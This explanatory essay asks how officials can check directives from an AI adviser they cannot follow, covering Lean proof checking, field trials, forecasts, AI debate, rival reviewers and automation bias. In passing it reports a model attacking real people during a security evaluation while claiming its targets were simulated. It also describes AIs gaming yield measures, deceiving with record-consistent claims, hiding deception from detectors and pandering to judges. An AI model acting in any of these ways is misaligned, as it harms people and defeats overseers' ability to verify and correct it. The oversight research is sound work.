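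An AI can also behave badly while suspecting that it is being tested. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often gave invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

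Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the farm system emptied the grain reserve in an exercise and said the famine was obviously invented, the ministry should still count that as a failure. Officials could also ask the system separately whether the famine looked real. If it said yes, they would have reason to doubt its excuse.

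### Human experts rationalise too

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than they apply to people. Human experts also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A minister who insists on knowing the true causes of an AI's advice may be asking for something no agronomist could provide either.

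An AI's stated reasons can help people check a directive even if they are not its real reasons, as long as people can test them for themselves. Suppose an agronomist recommends sorghum because her uncle sells the seed, but supports the recommendation with sound rainfall records. A rival agronomist can check the records, and if they show that sorghum is a good choice, her motive matters much less.

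The comparison between an AI adviser and a human agronomist is weaker when no rival expert can follow the argument, because the ministry then has to trust the adviser's aims. It knows far more about the agronomist's aims, since she depends on the same food as everyone else and could lose her job and reputation. Agronomists also want to please their superiors, but unlike the AI, they haven't been through huge numbers of training rounds that reward doing so.

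Human biases also differ from person to person. If 20 districts each have their own agronomist, one who favours an uncle distorts the plan in only one district. A single AI system that favours whatever the panel will approve could distort the plan in all 20, and its explanations would agree with one another, which might make them look more reliable.

The AI is easier to check in one respect, though, because a ministry can rerun it a thousand times, changing one number at a time, to see whether it still recommends sorghum if, for example, the springs are wetter. The developer can also inspect its activations. Nobody can rerun an agronomist's decision in this way. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about the AI's reasons than about the agronomist's, since more is available and a hidden fault could affect every district. A ministry that accepts the 4,000 pages as it would accept an agronomist's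 report gives up these tests, and it does not have the agronomist's career and reputation to rely on instead.

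## Can people check a directive they do not understand by other means?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

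Nobody had to follow the argument to check the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Experts had already vetted an exact statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. One of them took about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

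### What a proof checker needs

This works only if people can state exactly what they want to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily a statement goes wrong. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A mathematician who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" writes a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this statement as well formed, but it won't accept a proof of it.

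Code can also prove something true that isn't what the reader had in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to settle a question that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the code had passed could easily have concluded that it proved the main result.

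The checker has to be trustworthy too. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI try this without being asked. The remedy was to run each proof through several independent checkers. Breitner also built a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem.

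The claim "This is good farm policy" has neither an exact statement nor a trusted checker. To state it exactly, somebody would have to write down how much money a lower risk of famine is worth and how to weigh a northern grower's loss against a city family's cheaper bread. It would be much easier to leave something out than to forget about zero, and the land-use planners did leave something out when their score omitted milk. No checker can work out from axioms whether grain traders will cut their stocks. A computer could prove that moving 12% of the land gives the highest score in a particular model, but officials would still have to judge the model and the score.

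A computer program can check some parts of the sorghum directive. It can confirm that the district quotas add up to 12% of the northern wheat land and that the subsidies fit the budget. If the country eats 20,000 tonnes of grain a day, a 95-day reserve needs 1.9 million tonnes of storage, and the program would flag the directive if the silos could hold only 1.6 million. It can also compare the 8% subsidy cut with a law that forbids cuts above 10%. A law that requires ministers to treat regions "fairly" is much harder to check, because somebody must first turn "fairly" into numbers, and that translation can go wrong in the same way as a translation of Fermat's theorem.

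These checks take little effort and cover every line, so a ministry should run them on every directive. But a directive that would ruin the harvest could still pass them all.

### Judging a directive by the harvest

A ministry could instead ignore the reasons and see whether the directive works. It might draw lots to decide which districts follow the directive and which carry on as before, then compare their yields. The number of districts it needs in each group is

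*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where σ is how much yields vary between districts and δ is the gain the ministry hopes to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is really there. If districts vary by 15% and the directive promises 3%, the ministry needs about 392 districts in each group, or 784 in all. Many countries don't have that many.

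The formula assumes that each district's yield is independent of the others, that farmers do as the directive says, and that planting in one district doesn't affect its neighbours. The ministry would need fewer districts if it took their past yields into account. If past yields explained 64% of the variation, about 141 districts in each group would be enough. It could also draw lots among villages, as the monsoon experiment in Telangana did, but villages share markets and rivers, so effects would spill over from one group to the other.

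Large harms are much easier to detect than small gains. A trial needs only about 36 districts in each group to detect a 10% loss, and a handful of districts could reveal a collapse as large as Sri Lanka's. So trying the directive in two districts first is a reasonable precaution against disaster, even though it would provide almost no evidence about the promised 3% gain.

More districts cannot make up for a lack of dry springs, however. Sorghum is supposed to help in dry springs, and a trial with a thousand districts in one wet year would not test that. If dry springs come one year in five, a three-year trial has about a 51% chance of including none.

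If the ministry applies the directive everywhere at once, it has no comparison group and can only compare the years before with the years after. If national yields vary by 5% from year to year, the same formula requires about 44 seasons before the directive and 44 after to detect a 3% gain. This assumes that nothing else changes for 88 years, though seeds, machinery and the climate certainly would. A country that skips the trial may never learn what would have happened without the directive.

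### Delayed harm and gamed measures

A trial can only reveal harm that appears before it ends. A plan that drains the groundwater may raise yields for ten years, and the German spruce forests looked like a success for most of a century. The ministry can measure early signs of harm, such as a falling water table, but if nobody understands the directive, nobody may know which signs to measure.

The system may also raise the measured number without producing more food. A district with 80 hectares that yield 5 tonnes each and 20 that yield 3 averages 4.6 tonnes per hectare. If the directive leaves the poorer land fallow, the average rises to 5 tonnes, a gain of almost 9%, while the total harvest falls from 460 tonnes to 400. A system trained to raise yield per hectare could do this without anyone intending it. It could also send the best seed and most of the irrigation water to the trial districts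 if it could identify them. Officials can make both harder by hiding the list of trial districts from the system and by choosing some of the measures after the system has issued the directive.

Comparing the system's claims with old records is a weaker test than a trial. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) show why in *Friend or Foe*, using a medical example that also applies to fields. Suppose old records show that sorghum beats wheat on 40% of fields, but not which fields those are. A new soil map divides the fields into groups of 40% and 60%, and the ministry asks the AI how soil relates to success. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the fields that suit sorghum, and the AI reports this. In the worst case, the fields are the same, but a hostile AI reports that sorghum suits none of the smaller group and two thirds of the larger one. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim matches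 the records. The ministry then switches the larger group to sorghum, and every field in it does worse.

That is a worst case, and planting a few fields in each group would expose the lie. Where a trial isn't possible, Fudenberg and Liang suggest limiting how many cases the AI's advice can affect. If sorghum suits only a quarter of fields and the ministry lets the AI single out 1% of all fields, the AI can ruin at most that 1%. It cannot persuade the ministry to switch the other 99%, because the records show that most of them suit wheat. The limit also caps the benefit from an honest AI, and it works badly when the records are evenly balanced. If half the fields suit sorghum, the AI can make a case for switching the 99% instead.

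### How long a good record has to be

The ministry could perhaps trust the system because of its track record, but it would need about 300 directives without a disaster to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are disastrous. If the rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 299 in a row without a disaster would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Reaching 300 would take about six years at one directive a week, or three centuries at one planting plan a year.

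A rate of 1 in 100 isn't very comforting either, since the next 100 directives would have a 63% chance of including at least one disaster. The calculation also assumes that every directive carries the same risk. People can learn little about the risk of the first order to replant a tenth of the north from three hundred small changes to seed subsidies.

The harm from a directive can take years to appear, so the system's track record is shorter than it looks. Suppose the system issues 50 directives a year and a disaster takes ten years to show. The ministry will have results for 300 directives only after 16 years, when the system will have issued 800. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz tie authority to how well people do by following it, so the delay matters for legitimacy as well as safety.

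The record may also come from a version of the system that has since been replaced. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. They are still hopeful that people with good character, trained intuition and some knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without seeing its inner workings. Their main example is the military, where soldiers can practise in exercises. A farm minister, who sees one harvest a year, would get far less practice and so find this kind of judgement harder to acquire.

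Forecasts build up a record much faster. The ministry could require the system to attach several hundred forecasts to each directive, such as a 90% chance that sorghum survives in a given district. It could then score each one by the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, with lower scores being better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 every time. Over many forecasts, a system does best by stating the chances it actually calculates.

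Officials can test a claim that nobody can follow by asking the system for forecasts and comparing them with what happens. No official may understand the estimate on page 2,700 of how grain traders will react, but the ministry can ask how likely traders are to cut their stocks by ten days' worth before March, then check in March whether they did. Officials should choose the questions, since a system that chose its own could pick easy ones. Some questions can never be answered this way, such as what would have happened under the old plan. And a system that decides how much grain the state buys can help make its own price forecasts come true.

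### Two AIs and a judge

Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one of them, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. In training, the winner gets the reward. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

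For long calculations, there is a mathematical argument that it works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

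bits: enough to learn which step Bob means, plus Alice's result there and the two numbers that went into it. For a million steps this comes to about 23 bits, and for a billion to about 33. If Alice has made a mistake, an honest Bob can always win by pointing to it, and if she hasn't, he has nothing to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of short check is enough for every problem that an efficient debate can settle. These include problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

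The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and steps that the judge can check. Much of the ministry's budget would meet the second condition, because a rival AI could point to a single line and a clerk could check it with a calculator. But if the rival points to the estimate about grain traders, the official still has to judge a claim she could not assess before.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking a simple question into many hard ones. Both sides may know that one of a thousand subclaims is false without being able to find it, and then the honest debater loses. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that reduces it. Alice still breaks up the argument, but Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim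 is to be true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and show that it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins, so hiding a mistake no longer helps Alice.

Some correct arguments also lose under this method. Suppose the sorghum directive is right only if 100 separate claims are all true. Bob rates each at 99%, which is too close to certainty for Alice to prove him wrong. If the claims are independent, his ratings give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest Alice wins to stable arguments, which small changes in the probabilities don't overturn. They think people should distrust unstable arguments. In farm policy that seems sensible when the old plan is tolerable, but rejecting a correct warning of famine because the argument for it was unstable could be as harmful as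 accepting a bad directive.

### What happened when people judged debates

Experiments on debate before 2025 had mixed results. Debate helped mostly when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and less when the judge could see everything, so some of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the right passages.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people, using little-known scientific topics such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half started with a false belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

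This is a real improvement from a low starting point, but a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Confidence was also useful on its own, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy. A ministry could have several officials vote separately and send back any directive that left them unsure.

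*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found similar results for more familiar claims. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from one side lowered it slightly.

Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or early framing, without changing the facts of the case. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the tricks in an ordinary debate might be weaker. But a system trained to win debates would be rewarded for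 finding stronger ones.

### Weaker AIs as judges

A ministry with thousands of directives would probably want AI judges as well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the answering model defend itself. The critic made no clear difference in the other two. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong answers.

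The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judges tended to repeat its objection without verifying it. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a debate. A ministry could do this with old farm plans that contain known mistakes, though it would learn little about mistakes that no expert has spotted.

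Other experiments give mixed results on what helps the weakest judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra rebuttal during training nearly made up for a weaker judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3% better when two AIs worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse. But a weak judge may have no way to tell whether cooperating AIs have agreed on the truth or on a shared mistake.

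A wider capability gap makes these checks harder. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that tested four oversight methods as games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with a known answer, because researchers need one to measure accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion, so the researchers could measure who won but not whether the judge was right. When they told the AIs what sort of person the judge was, the AIs tended to pick the side the judge would favour, even when it contradicted the view they had given earlier. A farm system that knew its panel's politics might also argue for the side the panel would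 favour.

No one in these experiments had to judge a detailed policy such as the sorghum directive. Researchers could come closer by holding debates about directives that are about to be tested, recording the verdicts, and comparing them with the harvest. That would check the factual part of the dispute, but it would not show who ought to carry the risk.

### Rival models as reviewers

The ministry could also send each directive to models from competing companies and ask them to find faults. If each of three reviewers catches 70% of bad directives and their misses are independent, together they catch 97%. But suppose a fifth of bad directives contain a flaw that no current model can detect. Three reviewers that each catch 70% overall would then catch just under 80%, and thirty reviewers could not catch more than 80%.

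Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they learn from much the same text and use the same public data. The rain gauge on the drier hillside, for instance, would mislead all of them. Sending one reviewer to collect new rainfall data would therefore help more than adding five reviewers who read the old records.

In experiments that offer some evidence on this, Carro and colleagues (2026) gave about half the AI judges on each panel a false belief and had the panel discuss a debate. When seven judges came from a mix of five models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference in either kind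 of panel.

Reviewers raise false alarms too. If each of the three independently rejects 10% of good directives and any one of them can block a directive, the ministry loses about 27% of its good ones. It would do better to treat an objection as a reason to investigate, because disagreement, unlike agreement, gives officials something specific to check. If one model recommends moving 12% of the land and another recommends 4%, officials can ask both models which forecast they disagree about, and then test that forecast.

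### When might people stop checking?

A ministry might prefer to test the system thoroughly once and then defer to it. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer has proposed conditions under which people could reasonably hand over work they can't evaluate. He proposed them for AI systems that take over AI safety research, but they also make sense for farm policy. The system must not be faking its good behaviour in any serious way. It must look very competent and safe to the people who test it. And it must be likely to stay about as safe working on its own as it would with people still involved.

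Trials and scored forecasts can provide good evidence of competence. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system is faking good intentions, because a system that planned to misuse its authority later would also have reason to forecast accurately now. Clymer suggests comparing how a system changes its mind in response to new evidence with how the most reasonable people would. The ministry could try this with surprising results from a trial, though a system that recognised the test might behave well only while it was being tested.

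Clymer proposes crossing a wide capability gap in small steps, with each trusted system helping to build and test a slightly more capable successor. Asimov's mathematicians built the Machines in much this way, in ten steps. If each step had an independent 95% chance of preserving the system's good intentions, all ten would preserve them only about 60% of the time. Clymer replies that errors need not build up like this, because a trustworthy system would look for faults in its successor and fix them.

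Critics doubt that anyone could tell whether the fixes had worked. If developers find signs of deception and train the model until the signs disappear, they may have removed the deception or only taught the model to hide it. Clymer proposes keeping a second detection tool out of the training and using it to check the result. That would help if the two tools look for different signs, but a model that learned to hide deception from one might also have learned to hide it from the other.

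The ministry could start by deferring only on the fertiliser subsidy, where a mistake is quick to reverse. It should require much stronger evidence before it stops checking the planting plan.

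## What do officials do when a machine recommends?

Field trials and rival models can give a ministry good evidence against a directive, but an official still has to read that evidence and refuse to sign. Governments usually promise that a person will review what their AI systems recommend. Whether the review catches bad recommendations depends on how officials treat them alongside the rest of the day's work.

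### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. An official makes an error of commission if she follows wrong advice, for instance by approving the switch to sorghum even though northern weather stations have just recorded three wet springs in a row. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, she may never ask about groundwater if the 4,000 pages don't mention it.

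The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in decisions that people make with AI, including medical diagnoses. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

A randomised experiment with caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles found that people both follow bad advice and ignore good advice. The experiment involved 125 caseworkers, according to Nava PBC, the company that built the chatbot behind the project. Without the chatbot's suggestions, they answered 49% of the test questions correctly. Suggestions that were 96–100% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76%, but the caseworkers would have scored 96–100% by copying every suggestion. On the questions that people found easiest without help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds, which would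 reduce a 75% success rate to about 25%.

Telling reviewers to trust the machine less would therefore improve some of their answers and worsen others. They need to tell which suggestions are wrong, and that takes effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites older research in aviation and medicine, which found that people skip their own checks most often when their mental workload is high. It adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

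People do not defer to AI on everything. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people. Most of them entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won, while the rest acted as advisers. Some of those deciding talked it over with ChatGPT, some with a human adviser and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. Most people probably have a view on how generous they want to be, whereas a caseworker who doesn't know a benefit rule has no view to compare with the chatbot's answer. A minister might keep their own view on whether northern growers should bear the risk of a bad harvest, but accept the AI's estimate of that risk without question.

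### Advice that fits what officials already think

Officials can also accept advice selectively, following it when it matches their own view and finding fault with it when it doesn't. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for this selective behavior and for automation bias. Participants read a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow it when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively.

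The last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. The researchers ran it soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and they suggest the scandal had made officials more alert. That may be right, though civil servants might also differ from the public in other ways.

Police officers in another Dutch experiment did accept advice selectively. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), they trusted and followed a mock policing system's recommendations when these agreed with their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust.

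It can be sensible for officials to check advice more closely when they disagree with it, because advice that contradicts an experienced officer is more likely to be wrong than advice that agrees with her. But an AI that knows more than officials is most useful where it disagrees with them, and they will give little scrutiny to a mistake they share with it. If the farm minister has wanted to cut the fertiliser subsidy for years, she may go through the sorghum figures line by line but approve the 8% subsidy cut in a minute. A ministry could reduce this problem by assigning each part of a directive to a reviewer who would have preferred a different policy.

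### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as spotting wrong recommendations and correcting for bias. Second, by promising human oversight, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to justify or drop. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the error.

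A promise of oversight can legitimise a system. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company that sold it kept the formula secret. The court relied partly on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score. But a judge who can't see how the score weighs a defendant's record has little basis for deciding when to disagree.

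Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public would then review and approve these justifications. For the farm system, the ministry would have to test whether its panel catches bad planting plans, rather than just announce that it has one.

Some evidence about human oversight is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a faulty child-welfare tool showed staff wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff also used other information they had about each family. This suggests that oversight can work when reviewers have information that the machine lacks.

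Another reply is that Green's institutions also consist of people, so a parliament that can't judge the sorghum directive may not be able to judge the ministry's case for the farm system either. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that individual overseers may be incompetent or biased, and proposes rules that allow for this, such as collective decisions, limited terms and oversight of the overseers. Still, Green's proposal gives the public an easier question, because a citizen who knows nothing about sorghum can understand that a panel caught 4 of 20 faulty plans in a test.

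Both sides rely heavily on research about simpler tools, such as risk scores. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the public administration papers they examined drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Reviewers might be more careful or more trusting with a language model that answers objections than with a score from 1 to 20, so a ministry should test its own reviewers with its own system.

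### An ordinance in under a minute

Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia, left an unusually full record of how one official used AI to write laws. The reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions they had used in lawmaking. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager, handed over his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions.

In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another Georgia county's proposed rules for data centres and asked for a version for Kingsland. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, then wrote and edited most of the final text, including its standards for water and noise. Less than three months later, the council passed the ordinance three to none, and one member praised the work without knowing who had done it.

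A landowner then sought to rezone about 700 acres for a technology park, and residents objected. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the city had not held the public hearing that state law required. The council later rescinded the ordinance. According to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026), the ordinance cited a zoning district that the city reportedly doesn't have, and the water superintendent did not recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake.

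These errors were simple enough for people to catch. Anyone who compared the ordinance with the city's zoning map could have noticed the missing district, and the superintendent could tell that the fees were wrong. The council had weeks to check, but the text looked professional and nobody had told its members that a chatbot had written it.

The city adopted other texts even faster. ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and the city adopted it four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Spell told Hsieh that people review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. A careful reader would leave a good draft alone, so an unchanged text doesn't prove that nobody read it. The data centre ordinance is stronger evidence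 of weak review, because it contained mistakes that a careful reader would probably have found.

Kingsland may not be typical. Spell did work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or a grant writer, and few other governments released records as full as his. Most of the ChatGPT logs that reporters obtained from cities in Washington state showed staff doing routine jobs such as fixing spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails (OPB, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, 2025). But the same thing had happened before in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where a councillor submitted an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written. He didn't change it or tell his colleagues, and they passed it (Jeantet and Savarese, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, 2023).

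### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used machine learning to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The algorithm rated some families as riskier partly because of traits such as dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but, as Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, received no information about why the algorithm had flagged them. Knowing only that a family had been flagged, they had a reason to look for faults but no way to test whether the suspicion was sound.

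The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The sums were so large because officials and courts read the law to mean that parents who could not document their full share of the costs had no right to any of the benefit. A mother who received €12,000 might have to return all of it if she could document only €900 of the €1,000 she had to pay herself. People chose that rule, and human fraud teams also targeted whole groups of parents at once, so the algorithm was responsible for only part of the harm.

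A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month, and the government offered each victim at least €30,000. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

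Parents caught up in the scandal could appeal to judges, who were independent, had legal training and could overturn a decision. Yet the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In each appeal, the judges considered whether officials had applied the rule correctly, and the officials often had. Similarly, if the farm ministry's panel, auditors and courts all accept that more food per hectare is the right goal, adding another reviewer won't reveal that the goal is wrong.

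### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and didn't use machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a student has no income for the first half of the year and claims benefits, then earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the second half and claims nothing. She owes nothing, but the scheme averages her A$13,000 over the whole year, which gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the scheme calculates that the state overpaid her by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, and bills her A$2,600. Anyone who did this sum with her payslips would see the mistake. Staff used to make such checks, but the scheme left it largely to recipients to find old payslips and prove the debt wrong.

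The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which catalogues disputes over government algorithms, lists the case at $2.4 billion.

Some reviewers caught the problem but had no power to stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned before it began that averaging might be unlawful, and from 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that debts based on averages had no legal basis. The department didn't appeal these rulings, though an appeal might have led to a binding precedent, and it kept sending out bills until late 2019.

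Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment insurance fraud. The state later reviewed the accusations and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which people had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement might not explain the whole gap. Even if it did, it was a poor safeguard, since nearly half of the accusations involving people were still wrong.

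### What makes reviewers miss things

Robodebt raised the number of debt inquiries from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. If each official could check ten a day, the department would have needed 400 of them to keep up at the peak. Green also describes overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

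More time may not be enough if mistakes are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. Reading a farm plan is very different from searching an image, but the effect could be similar. As an AI system improves, its reviewers see fewer bad directives and may become worse at noticing the ones that remain.

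Reviewers also have reason to worry about blame. In a 2021 experiment, about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not bring the doctor a similar benefit.

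An official who expects such judgements will sign directives that she thinks are probably bad. Suppose she would get one unit of blame for approving a bad directive and four for rejecting a good one. If she thinks the chance that a directive is bad is *p*, she protects herself by rejecting it only if

*p* > 4(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 80%. Now suppose a bad directive would cost the country 50 million coins, and rejecting a good one would cost 10 million. The country would want her to reject it whenever *p* is above about 17%. Between 17% and 80%, she protects herself by signing and the country loses. The UAE's plan to assess ministers on how quickly they adopt AI could widen this gap.

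Reviewers may lose skill as well. A European Commission study (2026) found that civil servants who use generative AI worry about relying on it too much and losing their skills. Some evidence from medicine suggests this can happen quickly. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

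### What has helped in tests

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance on it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar measures with 199 people in 2021. The measures worked better than adding explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) proposes requiring officials in New Zealand's public service to record their own judgement before they see an AI's recommendation.

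An official could easily write down her own estimate of 60 days for the grain reserve before she sees the AI's 95, then use the difference to decide what to ask about. The method is less useful for the planting plan if nobody in the ministry can still make one.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A list of silos and their capacities would therefore help an official check the reserve, while ten pages on how grain traders think might make her more confident without helping her check it.

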